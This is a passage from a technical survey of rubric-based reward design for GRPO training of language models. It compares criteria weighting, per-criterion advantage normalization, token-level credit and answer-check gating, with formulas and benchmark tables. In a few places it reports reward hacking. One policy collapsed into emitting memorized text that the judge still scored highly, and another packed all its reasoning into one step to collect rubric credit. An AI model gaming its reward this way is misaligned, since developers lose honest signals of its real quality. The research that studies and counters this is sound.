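3. The copy, which still has the criteria in its prompt, computes the probabilities of the next token at each position in the best ordinary response. An additional loss pulls the policy, which does not get the criteria, toward those probabilities.

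The second step rejects responses that newly meet the target criterion but no longer meet others. Only 44.9% of guided responses passed this test. Without this step, the HealthBench score of a policy trained with the teacher alone fell from 38.6% to 37.5%.

A saturated criterion needs a finer distinction instead. A model proposes narrower child criteria, and the method keeps up to three that some responses in the group pass and others fail. If $v$ is the verdict on the original criterion and $c_1, \ldots, c_m$ are the verdicts on its children, the contribution to the reward becomes

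$$\frac{w}{W}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} c_k\right]$$

where $w$ is the criterion's weight and $W$ is the total positive weight. A criterion worth 0.2 of the reward with two children keeps 0.1 for itself and gives each child 0.05, so the topic as a whole counts no more than before.

The table shows average scores on four medical and science tests.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
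|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 45.0 | 56.5 |
| Simplified POW3R weights | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| Teacher only | 46.3 | 57.6 |
| Child criteria only | 47.0 | 57.3 |
| Both | 47.2 | 59.1 |

The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 2.1 and 2.6 points, and the gaps were similar with a second judge. The researchers used one random seed, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Discarding uniform groups and sampling new prompts, as in *DAPO*, is much simpler and came within half a point of the full method on the two medical tests.

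Of 931 criteria that were out of reach before training, the trained policy met 42.9% in at least one of eight unguided responses, while a policy trained with ordinary GRPO met 35.0%. More than half remained out of reach, although the untrained model could meet most such criteria when asked to.

The child criteria have to fit the response as well as separate it from others. When the researchers shuffled them, 90% of response pairs still received different rewards, but agreement with an independent judge's ranking fell to 53.6%, compared with 60.8% for the correct child criteria and 57.7% for the original criteria alone.

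### Focal Reward: more weight on what is poorly met

*Focal Reward* leaves the criteria as they are and moves weight toward the ones that even the better responses in a group meet poorly. The judge compares responses in pairs and scores them from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The method first ranks the responses with the base weights. It then computes $P_k$, the average score on criterion $k$ as a fraction of the maximum, with higher-ranked responses counting for more. The new weight is proportional to

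$$w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose three criteria have equal base weights and $P_k$ values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Ignoring $\epsilon$, their new shares of the weight are 3%, 13% and 83%. The method recalculates the weights for every group.

Giving a criterion a higher weight has no effect if every response gets the same score on it, but responses that would all fail a pass/fail check often get different scores on a 0 to 10 scale.

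The researchers compared Focal Reward with fixed weights by training three policies, the largest being Qwen3-30B-A3B, on general and science prompts. They called a criterion hard if the untrained model averaged below 5 on it and easy if it averaged above 8.5. Focal Reward raised the pass rate on hard criteria by 5 to 10 percentage points in all six combinations of policy and domain, for example from 39.2% to 47.4% for Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts. Pass rates on easy criteria changed by less than one percentage point, and the responses were shorter. Policies trained with Focal Reward still failed more than half of the checks on hard criteria.

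Adjusting the weights raised scores by an average of 1.3 to 2.5 points across six benchmarks over the same base weights without the adjustment. The gain depended on continuing to update the weights. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the full method scored 48.6 on the four general benchmarks, compared with 46.0 when its weights were calculated once and then frozen, and 46.1 with equal weights. Yazdani and colleagues also reported their clearest gains on harder criteria, but they used estimated quality instead of a weighted sum.

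### RISE-RL: repeated misses become guidance

*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also puts criteria into the prompt, but selects them by a priority score, which is the criterion's weight times the number of ordinary responses that miss it. If six of eight responses miss a criterion of weight 5, its priority is 30, which ranks it above a criterion of weight 3 that all eight miss, at 24. The five criteria with the highest priority go into the prompt, and the policy uses it to write a second group of responses.

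The method keeps guided responses whose reward on the full rubric exceeds the average of the ordinary group. A separate loss trains the policy to produce them from the original prompt, with most of the weight on tokens the policy would otherwise be unlikely to write. The guided responses stay outside the GRPO group, so they do not lower the advantages of ordinary ones. Once guidance no longer adds much reward, the method removes it and continues with ordinary GRPO.

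This method beat ordinary rubric training by an average of 1.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.3 points for Qwen3-14B across eight benchmarks in writing, chat, health and science. In a science test with Qwen3-4B, choosing criteria by priority scored 63.1, compared with 60.5 for choosing the five with the highest weights and 59.5 for choosing five at random.

Hou and colleagues also tracked 391 criteria on 16 health questions. Of these, 230 were difficult, meaning that at most two of eight initial responses met each one, and 100 were well satisfied, meaning that at least six did. The table gives the percentage met without guidance in the prompt.

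| Training step | Difficult, ordinary training | Difficult, RISE-RL | Well satisfied, ordinary training | Well satisfied, RISE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| 200 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 |
| 300 | 25.9 | 33.1 | 82.5 | 86.2 |

The advantage appeared only at the last checkpoint, and 16 questions are a small sample. On one of them, RISE-RL's guidance made the policy reliable at adding a standard caution but hardly improved its answer to the question. A woman nearly 36 weeks pregnant asks whether she can drive to Lake Tahoe, which is at a higher altitude than her home. One criterion requires a disclaimer and advice to consult her obstetric provider. All eight responses missed it before training, five missed it after ordinary training, and none missed it after RISE-RL. Another criterion requires a balanced judgment of whether the trip is reasonable. All eight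 responses missed it both before and after ordinary training, and seven missed it after RISE-RL.

### Criteria that pull against each other

Two criteria can both separate the responses in a group and still teach nothing together. Suppose one criterion requires a sales email to stay under 100 words and another requires a detailed case study. If every response meets exactly one of them, then $v_2 = 1 - v_1$, and the two contribute

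$$w_1 v_1 + w_2(1 - v_1) = w_2 + (w_1 - w_2)\,v_1$$

A rubric may give weight $w_1$ to an email being short and $w_2$ to it being detailed. If every email meets exactly one of these criteria, the pair acts like a single criterion for shortness with weight $w_1 - w_2$, plus a constant. With equal weights, short and detailed emails earn the same reward from the pair, so it does not push the update toward either. Both criteria may have pass rates of 50%, so counting inactive criteria would not flag them.

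The cancellation ends if one response meets both criteria, because it scores above the rest. If no response can meet both, judge errors can determine the direction of training. In that case, an all-or-nothing reward would give every response 0 unless the judge made a mistake.

Content criteria can also outweigh a single criterion for brevity, as in the 30-criterion rubric for a short sales email. This may explain why the policy in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues less often met the criteria that required it to avoid something, while it improved on criteria for added content.

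The other evidence for such conflicts is also indirect. Fewer than half of *RuACT*'s guided responses beat the best ordinary response overall, even though their prompts included criteria that every ordinary response had missed. Hou and colleagues got better writing by including five missed criteria in the prompt than by including all of them, and suggest that longer lists add overlapping or competing requirements. Computing separate advantages for different capabilities would not resolve conflicts between incompatible requirements either.

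In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) address a related problem by withholding the reward. They train a model to interpret ambiguous behavior, such as whether "Nice job" is praise or sarcasm, without labeled answers. A frozen model writes tests for and against each candidate answer, and the answer's score is the share of supporting tests that hold minus the share of opposing tests that hold. If the best answers tie, the method adds up to two more tests, and if they still tie, no response earns a reward. These tests concern which answer is true, not which requirement matters more, but a rubric reward could also skip undecided prompts.

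Finding conflicts between rubric criteria takes less work before training. Yu and colleagues already use the model that writes the rubric to check that a trusted answer meets every essential criterion. Extending this check to all positive criteria would reveal any incompatible pair, because no answer could meet both.

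## A separate advantage for each criterion

Ordinary GRPO adds up the verdicts before it compares the responses, so two criteria can cancel out or hide each other in the total. A developer can instead compare the responses on each criterion and then add up the results.

### Normalizing before adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method for training with several rewards at once, such as correctness and length. Applied to a rubric, it has three steps.

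1. For each criterion, subtract the group's mean verdict and divide by the standard deviation of the group's verdicts.
2. Add up the results for each response, using the criterion weights.
3. Normalize these sums over all responses in the training batch.

$$A_{ij} = \frac{v_{ij}-\bar v_j}{\sigma_j} \qquad\qquad A_i = \sum_j w_j A_{ij} \qquad\qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}+\epsilon}$$

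Here $v_{ij}$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ for response $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the decoupled advantage. If every response gets the same verdict on a criterion, the decoupled advantages for that criterion are all zero.

The last step keeps the advantages from growing with the number of criteria. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without it. The sums $A_i$ in each group already add up to zero, so this step only divides them all by one number. *CorrGRPO* (2026) replaces that number with one based on the correlations between rewards, which multiplies every GDPO advantage in the batch by the same factor. A group in which only a low-weight criterion varies therefore keeps its small advantages, whereas ordinary GRPO gives such a group as much weight in the update as any other.

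The table applies the first two steps to the four-response example, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Response | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Weighted sum | Ordinary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.58 | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.28 | −0.73 |
| B | −1.73 | +1 | −0.58 | +1 | −0.41 | −0.73 |
| C | +0.58 | +1 | +1.73 | −1 | +0.78 | +1.70 |
| D | +0.58 | −1 | −0.58 | +1 | −0.08 | −0.24 |

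If these four responses were the whole batch, the last step would turn the weighted sums into −0.61, −0.88, +1.68 and −0.18. A and B no longer tie. B is the only response that misses criterion 1, so it loses 0.4 × 1.73 = 0.69 there, more than the 0.4 it gains from criteria 2 and 4.

### Which ties disappear

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove that summing rewards must lose this kind of difference. They train models to caption images, using three judge-scored rewards for correctness, coverage and language. GRPO computes advantages only from the totals, so if one response's scores change but its total does not, and the other responses stay the same, every advantage in the group stays the same. With three rewards, all score combinations with a given total lie on a plane, and GRPO treats them identically. Normalizing each reward separately can distinguish them, because each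 reward has its own mean and standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues count the distinct outcomes in the smallest case, with two responses and two pass/fail rewards. The responses' total rewards can form six different pairs. GRPO turns these into only two sets of advantages, 0 and 0 or −0.71 and +0.71. GDPO produces three, because a response that earns both rewards while the other earns neither gets +1.41 instead of +0.71. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also produces three in this case, but with more responses or more rewards, GDPO produces many more distinct advantages than either version of GRPO.

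Separate normalization breaks fewer ties than these counts suggest. If all the criteria in a group have the same standard deviation, dividing each criterion by it is the same as dividing the sum, and every tie remains. This happens in one of Liu and colleagues' own examples, where three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, so their totals are equal. The paper states that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages. That is true for each reward alone, but when the two rewards have equal weight, their advantages add up to zero for all three responses.

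### Rarely met criteria gain value

Under a weighted sum, a response that meets criterion $j$ scores $w_j$ points more than one that misses it, however many other responses meet it. After separate normalization, the gap is

$$\frac{w_j}{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

where $p_j$ is the criterion's pass rate in the group. The gap is $2w_j$ when half the responses meet the criterion and $3.02\,w_j$ when one in eight does. It is also $3.02\,w_j$ when seven in eight do, so a response that alone omits a warning loses more than it would under a sum.

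This can reverse the developer's priorities. Suppose that half the answers to the bicarbonate question recommend the right dose (weight 5), and one in eight explains why the first correction is only partial (weight 4). The dose is then worth 5 × 2 = 10 and the explanation 4 × 3.02 = 12.1. All else being equal, an answer with the explanation and a wrong dose outranks an answer with the right dose and no explanation, whereas the weighted sum would rank them the other way around.

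Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effective weight of every criterion whose scores vary equal to its assigned weight. The correlation-aware weights of Shen and colleagues do the same for unrelated criteria with equal weights. An assigned weight then sets how much a criterion contributes to the differences between responses, and no longer how many points a response earns for meeting it.

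Separate normalization also gives harder criteria larger updates, because it replaces the factor $p(1-p)$ in a criterion's update with its square root. For criteria with pass rates of 30% and 2%, this would shrink the ratio between the updates from more than ten to about three if the pass rate in every group matched the true one. But with a 2% pass rate, 85% of groups of eight contain no response that meets the criterion and so give it no update, and the ratio falls only to about eight.

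### Gains over a normalized sum

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on rewards that programs compute. For tool calling, one reward checked whether the model called the right tools with the right inputs, and the other checked the output format. For math, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on science questions, with rewards for accuracy and format.

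In the table, the tool-calling scores are accuracies averaged over five runs, the math scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the science scores combine accuracy and format on two benchmarks.

| Task and policy | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Math, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.8 | 55.0 |
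| Math, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| Math, Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 70.9 |
| Science, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 68.0 |

Separate normalization scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, and its average lead across all eight was 1.4 points. The gap was below one point in half of the comparisons and largest for the smallest policies. In the math runs, GDPO also kept more responses within the length limit. On AIME competition problems, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit in 0.2% of responses under GDPO, compared with 2.1% under GRPO.

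On coding problems with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points on four benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the difference shrank to between −0.3 and +0.7 points, although GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its responses were too long.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation did worse than either method. Without it, the smaller tool-calling model reached 29.3% accuracy and never learned the required format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, which probably made the format reward too small a part of the signal.

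*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar 2% gain in accuracy over GRPO on questions about images. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a checklist score for how well an image matches its prompt with a learned preference score. Training an image generator on either score alone lowered the other, while GDPO raised both.

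These experiments normalize two to four broad rewards, whereas a typical rubric has 7 to 20 criteria. The rewards also measure different things, such as correctness and format, and their spreads differ more than those of pass/fail criteria. For a rubric, normalizing each criterion separately may therefore improve less on normalizing the sum of the pass/fail verdicts.

### When weights fail to set priorities

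Liu and colleagues also tested whether developers can use weights to make one reward matter more. Their smallest math model learned within about 100 steps to keep its responses short, and its accuracy dropped at first. They tried to prioritize correctness in the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. With both GRPO and GDPO, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the length constraint.

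Giving the length reward only to correct responses worked better. With this gate, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO with the same gate reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of responses too long. With the gate in place, lowering the length weight steadily loosened the length limit.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, lists four attempts to use GDPO with several reward components, none of which beat a single reward gated on correctness. The first attempt used five components, which diluted the signal from each. The collection recommends gating additional rewards behind correctness instead of normalizing them alongside it. These attempts are weak evidence against GDPO itself, because one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

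### Noise in criteria that hardly vary

Ordinary GRPO magnifies small differences in the total reward. Normalizing each criterion separately magnifies small differences on every criterion, including those where the only differences are judge errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation leaves a minimum amount of noise in the update. This minimum is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples it.

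Suppose every response meets a criterion, but the judge wrongly fails 5% of them at random. At least one response then gets a wrong verdict in 34% of groups of eight. If exactly one does, that response's decoupled advantage on the criterion is −2.65. Under a weighted sum, this noise adds about a fifth as much variance to the rewards as an equally weighted criterion that half the responses meet. After separate normalization, it adds about a third as much.

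Graded scores make this worse, because a spread of 0.005 between responses can count as much as a spread of 0.5. Chen and colleagues rely on the small constant in the denominator to stabilize a reward that barely varies. That constant has to be tiny to leave normal groups unchanged, so it helps little unless the spread is also tiny. The stretched scores in RLR3 carry a similar risk, which Yu and colleagues limit with a cap.

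Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, set explicit conditions. In their method, RSRL, a criterion contributes to the advantage only if

- its reliability rating is at least 0.8;
- at least six of the eight responses have a valid verdict;
- the standard deviation of its scores is more than 0.05 of the scoring range.

A criterion that fails any of these contributes zero, and its weight does not pass to the others. RSRL also clips each decoupled advantage to between −5 and 5.

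These guards are weak. With pass/fail verdicts, the smallest non-zero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33, so the spread condition keeps a criterion even when its only variation comes from one wrong verdict. On a scale from 0 to 10, the condition excludes a criterion if one response scores a point lower than the rest, but not if that response scores two points lower. The clipping never takes effect, because no decoupled advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. In the science experiments, the researchers set the reliability of every criterion to 1, so the reliability condition excluded nothing.

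### Extra credit for the weakest capability

RSRL also addresses ties that remain after separate normalization. It sorts the criteria for each question into two to five capabilities, such as explaining causes or assessing evidence, and averages the decoupled advantages within each one. The baseline advantage is the mean of these averages. RSRL then finds the policy's weakest capability and gives extra credit to responses whose advantage on it exceeds their baseline advantage.

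In one of the paper's examples, eight responses differ on two capabilities. Two responses are good at both, two at neither, two only at the weaker capability and two only at the other. The four one-sided responses all have a baseline advantage of 0. The extra credit raises the two that are good at the weaker capability to +0.76 and lowers the other two to −0.76. The responses good at both still have the highest advantage, +1.19. A final check discards the adjustment if it would reverse an order that is the same under the baseline and the weaker capability.

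Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,460 science questions and compared RSRL with a simpler method that averages the decoupled advantages of all active criteria.

| Test | Before training | Averaged decoupled advantages | RSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 64.5 | 69.4 | 71.9 |
| SQAv2 (scientific literature questions) | 81.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.8 | 45.2 | 47.6 |
| Held-out rubric questions | 50.8 | 54.9 | 55.0 |

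RSRL led by 1.8 to 2.6 points on three tests and by 0.1 on the fourth. Part of the lead may come from its second component, which adds criteria for the weakest capability to the prompt for some responses, but the ablations don't show how much. On 128 development questions, RSRL scored 55.4 and the simpler method 54.3, but RSRL scored only 48.5 without the extra credit and 48.4 without the prompting. Removing either component alone gave a much worse result than removing both, which suggests large differences between runs or an interaction that the paper does not explain. The study also has no otherwise identical baseline that normalizes a plain sum.

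### Credit for single steps

Separate advantages still give every token in a response the same signal. In their study of step-wise rubric rewards, Xie and colleagues had a judge check each reasoning step in 1,000 math solutions to measure how often that signal is wrong for a step. Of the steps in solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% were wrong but would be reinforced. Of the steps in solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% were correct but would be discouraged.

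Their method asks the judge which step each criterion concerns. It adds up the points for each step and compares them with the points for the same step number in the other responses. A token $t$ in step $k$ of response $i$ then gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i^{(t)} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r} + \frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $r_i$ is mainly the result of the answer check and $d_{k,i}$ is the rubric credit for the step. The mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ cover the responses with at least one criterion for step $k$. The comparison assumes that step 3 does similar work in every response, which need not be true. The judge and human annotators agreed on the step 80.7% of the time.

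The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric score for the whole response | 68.96 |
| Step-wise credit, answer and rubric merged into one reward | 72.06 |
| Step-wise credit, separate advantages | 72.53 |
| Step-wise credit, separate advantages, no normalization across responses | 56.76 |

Moving credit to steps accounts for most of the gain. Separate advantages added 0.47 points on average, but the merged reward did better on three of the six benchmarks. Normalization across responses mattered far more. Without it, a criterion that every response met still produced a positive advantage each time, and the policy learned to put all its reasoning into a single step, which received all the rubric credit.

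Step-wise credit also reduced the share of AIME 2025 responses stuck in repeated self-correction from 48.1% to 26.5%. Xie and colleagues argue that separate advantages remove the incentive to exploit the rubric, because rubric noise cannot enter the baseline for the answer. Some incentive remains, however, since a step that receives undeserved rubric credit still gets a higher advantage than the same step in other responses.

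### Credit for single tokens

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, assign credit to tokens without asking the judge for a location. They subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The advantage of a response is then exactly the sum of one credit per criterion:

$$A_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \qquad\qquad A_{ij} = \frac{w_j\,(v_{ij}-\bar v_j)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In the four-response example, A and B both have an advantage of −0.15. A's credits for the four criteria are +0.10, −0.15, −0.05 and −0.05, while B's are −0.30, +0.15, −0.05 and +0.05.

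To find the tokens that a criterion concerns, CoCA runs the policy over the finished response twice, with and without the criterion in the prompt. Tokens at which the predicted probabilities change most get the largest weights $\omega_{ij,t}$. These weights average 1 over the response, so they move a criterion's credit around without changing its total. The advantage of a token is

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\omega_{ij,t}$$

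Suppose a token in B has a weight of 3 for criterion 2, 0.5 for criterion 1 and 1 for the others. Its advantage is −0.15 + 0.45 − 0.05 + 0.05 = +0.30, so the update makes the token more likely even though B scored below average. An ordinary update would make every token in B less likely. The overall advantage had the opposite sign to the credit for at least one criterion in 54.6% of medical responses and 50.4% of science responses.

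Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and averaged the scores on seven medical and science benchmarks.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 |
| Same advantage for every token | 60.3 |
| POW3R | 61.1 |
| Total advantage spread unevenly, one pattern for all criteria | 61.7 |
| CoCA | 64.5 |
| CoCA with token weights in shuffled positions | 53.1 |

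CoCA beat ordinary rubric training by 4.2 points, more than most of the gains from separate normalization. The shuffled version scored below the untrained model, so credit has to reach the right tokens. CoCA also led on the two benchmarks with fixed answers, by 3.8 points on MedQA and 2.8 on GPQA-Diamond, where it could not gain by exploiting a rubric judge. To limit computation, CoCA locates only the two criteria with the largest credits in each response, which takes at most two extra passes through the policy. The reported results use the best-scoring setting in each domain for how strongly credit concentrates on a few tokens, so the lead may be somewhat too high.

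### Separate policies

Liang and colleagues argue that decoupled advantages are not enough. GDPO normalizes the rewards separately but then adds them, so conflicting aims still compete within one update of the same parameters. The mirror-image example, in which the advantages cancel under both methods, supports this.

Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and one further policy that learns to produce responses failing on any reward. All of them share a single language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. To write each token, PRISM combines their outputs:

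$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}$$

Here $z_k^{+}$ contains the scores that the policy for reward $k$ gives to possible next tokens, and $z^{-}$ contains the failure policy's scores. A developer can change the weights $\alpha_k$ after training to shift the balance between the rewards. The rewards are not fully separated, because updates for each one still change the shared model.

On the science questions, PRISM scored 62.7 with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Most of that gain came from better formatting. On the harder of the two benchmarks, the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 26% to 81%, while accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. With Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM scored 69.3, compared with 68.7 for the best other method. The paper reports a lead of 8.0 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of the averages behind it does not match its components. Recalculating that average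 the way the paper does for the other methods reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

PRISM is better suited to a few fixed rewards than to a rubric. Its memory and computation grow with the number of policies, and 20 criteria would need 21 policies. Most rubrics also have different criteria for each prompt, while PRISM needs rewards that recur across prompts. To use PRISM with a rubric, a developer would have to sort the criteria into a few shared groups, such as RSRL's capabilities, and conflicts between criteria within a group would remain.

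## Rubric scores combined with answer checks and format rewards

Some prompts have both a rubric and a final answer that a program can check. A response can then earn credit for the correct answer, the rubric criteria and the right output format, and the developer has to decide how much each should count. A training run can also mix prompts, using an answer check for math problems and a rubric for essays. Reward scales matter less in that case, because GRPO compares a response only with others to the same prompt. One kind of prompt can still dominate training if responses to the same prompt receive different rewards more often for that kind.

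### When a wrong answer outranks a correct one

The simplest rule for one response adds the rewards. Let $a$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $s$ be the rubric score between 0 and 1, and let $w$ be the weight of the answer check:

$$r = w\,a + (1-w)\,s$$

If the answer check has weight $w$ and the rubric score has weight $1-w$, a wrong answer earns a higher reward than a correct one when its rubric score is higher by more than $w/(1-w)$. With an answer weight of 0.3, a lead of 0.43 is enough. With a weight above 0.5, this can't happen, because two rubric scores differ by at most 1.

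Suppose four responses answer the bicarbonate question. The answer check accepts a dose of 150 mEq, and the rubric covers everything else.

- E recommends 150 mEq with hardly any explanation and scores 0.3 on the rubric.
- F explains the calculation and the risks well but recommends all 780 mEq at once. It scores 0.9.
- G recommends 150 mEq, explains it well and scores 0.8.
- H recommends 300 mEq, explains it poorly and scores 0.4.

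The table gives the advantages under five rules. The first three use an answer weight of 0.3. The last two normalize the answer check and the rubric score separately and add them with equal weight.

| Rule | E (correct) | F (wrong) | G (correct) | H (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −0.29 | +0.29 | +1.38 | −1.38 |
| Rubric credit only for correct answers | +0.46 | −0.94 | +1.42 | −0.94 |
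| Weighted sum, veto on giving the full dose at once | +0.31 | −1.31 | +1.42 | −0.42 |
| Separate normalization over the whole group | −0.18 | +0.18 | +1.78 | −1.78 |
| Separate normalization, rubric part among correct answers only | 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

The plain sum makes the dangerous answer F more likely and the correct answer E less likely. The veto prevents this only because someone foresaw F's mistake, and H still gets its rubric points. Normalizing each reward separately over the whole group, as in GDPO, does not help, because F's lead on the rubric is larger than E's lead on the answer check when each is measured relative to the group's spread on that score.

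A higher answer weight would put E back above F. But if no answer in the group is correct, the one with the best rubric score gets a positive advantage whatever the weight.

### Rubric credit only for correct answers

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search the web for answers to questions built from chains of clues. Each answer is short, so a judge can compare it with the known one. But an agent can find the right answer by following one or two clues and ignoring the rest, and the answer check rewards this as much as a thorough search.

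Their rubric, CaRR, splits each question into single factual statements about people, places or things that the agent has to identify. A statement counts if the final response names everything it refers to, the cited web pages support it, and other supported statements link it to the final answer. The rubric score $s$ is the share of statements that count. Their training method, C-GRPO, combines it with the answer check:

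$$r = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,a\,\frac{s}{\max_j s_j}$$

The maximum is taken over the response group, and $\alpha$ is 0.3 in the main runs. A response earns 0 if its answer is wrong, it has a format error, or it exceeds the token or search limit. Otherwise, it earns between 0.7 and 1.

The table shows the average accuracy of a four-billion-parameter policy on four search benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
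|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3 |
| Answer check only ($\alpha = 0$) | 28.7 |
| C-GRPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 30.8 |
| C-GRPO, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 36.6 |
| C-GRPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 32.4 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$, without requiring names | 34.3 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$, without requiring a link to the answer | 31.9 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$, rubric credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

Giving rubric credit to wrong answers worked worse than using no rubric, even though an answer weight of 0.7 keeps every wrong answer's score below every correct one's. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers getting positive advantages in groups with few correct answers or many overlong responses, which were common early in training. If six of eight responses exceed the length limit and the other two are wrong but earn 0.2 from the rubric, those two each get an advantage of +1.73.

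The rubric may have made this worse. The judge does not compare the names in a response with the true ones, so a well-cited chain of evidence for the wrong answer can earn credit. E-GRPO, an earlier method used as a baseline, gives wrong answers partial credit for the share of true names they found. In the same tests, it beat the answer check alone by 1.9 points at four billion parameters and 1.4 at 30 billion. But with the shorter context length used in training, it was 2.0 points worse than the answer check at 30 billion. Credit for wrong answers is therefore not always harmful, but it has to reflect real progress toward the right one.

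On questions that all the agents solved, training the 30-billion-parameter agent with the answer check alone lowered its number of supported and linked statements from 4.5 to 4.0 out of about 10, while C-GRPO raised it to 5.2. The agents trained with the answer check alone learned to stop searching once the last few clues suggested an answer.

### One normalization or two

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different weakness of the answer check. As a policy improves at math, more groups of responses contain only correct answers and give no signal. In the paper's runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%.

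A rubric score can separate correct solutions by the quality of their reasoning. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, sees the problem, a reference solution and the response, and gives the reasoning a single score of 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for minor issues or 1 for sound work. Training collapsed when this score was the only reward. Accuracy on the competition problems in OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% over 300 steps, then stagnated as the responses grew longer. After step 600 it fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the training reward approached its maximum of 1.0. By then the policy was writing memorized text unrelated to the question, and the judge still gave it high scores.

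PAPO therefore uses two advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{\sigma_a} + \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_i - \bar s_C}{\sigma_{s,C}} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$C$ is the set of correct responses in the group, and $\bar s_C$ and $\sigma_{s,C}$ are the mean and standard deviation of their rubric scores. The second term is also 0 if fewer than two responses are correct. A wrong answer can't gain from a high rubric score, so the collapse can't happen that way.

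The MiMo-V2.6 developers multiplied the answer check by the rubric score, $r = a\,s$, which also gives wrong answers zero reward. The next table compares these rules on two groups of eight answers. The mixed group has three correct answers with sound reasoning, one correct answer with a minor flaw, and four wrong answers. In the other group, all eight are correct and one has a minor flaw.

| Reward | Mixed: sound | Mixed: flawed | Mixed: wrong | All correct: sound | All correct: flawed |
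|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C-GRPO, $\alpha = 0.3$ | +1.07 | +0.76 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Product | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| PAPO | +1.58 | −0.73 | −1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When every answer in a group is correct, the three combined rewards give identical advantages, because GRPO's normalization removes the constant and the factor $\alpha$. A rubric weight of 0.1 then has the same effect as one of 0.5. The weight matters only in groups with both correct and incorrect answers, where C-GRPO still reinforces a correct answer with flawed reasoning and PAPO discourages it.

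On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 46.3% with the answer check, 46.7% with the product and 51.3% with PAPO. Tan and colleagues suggest that the product gives almost no signal when all answers are correct and have similar rubric scores. The table contradicts this, since dividing by the standard deviation turns even small differences into full-sized advantages. Their other explanation, that the gap between right and wrong answers hides differences in reasoning when a group contains both, is more convincing. A variant that normalized the rubric scores over the whole group, with 0 for wrong answers, reached 49.6%, so normalizing rubric scores separately from the answer check accounts for most of the gain.

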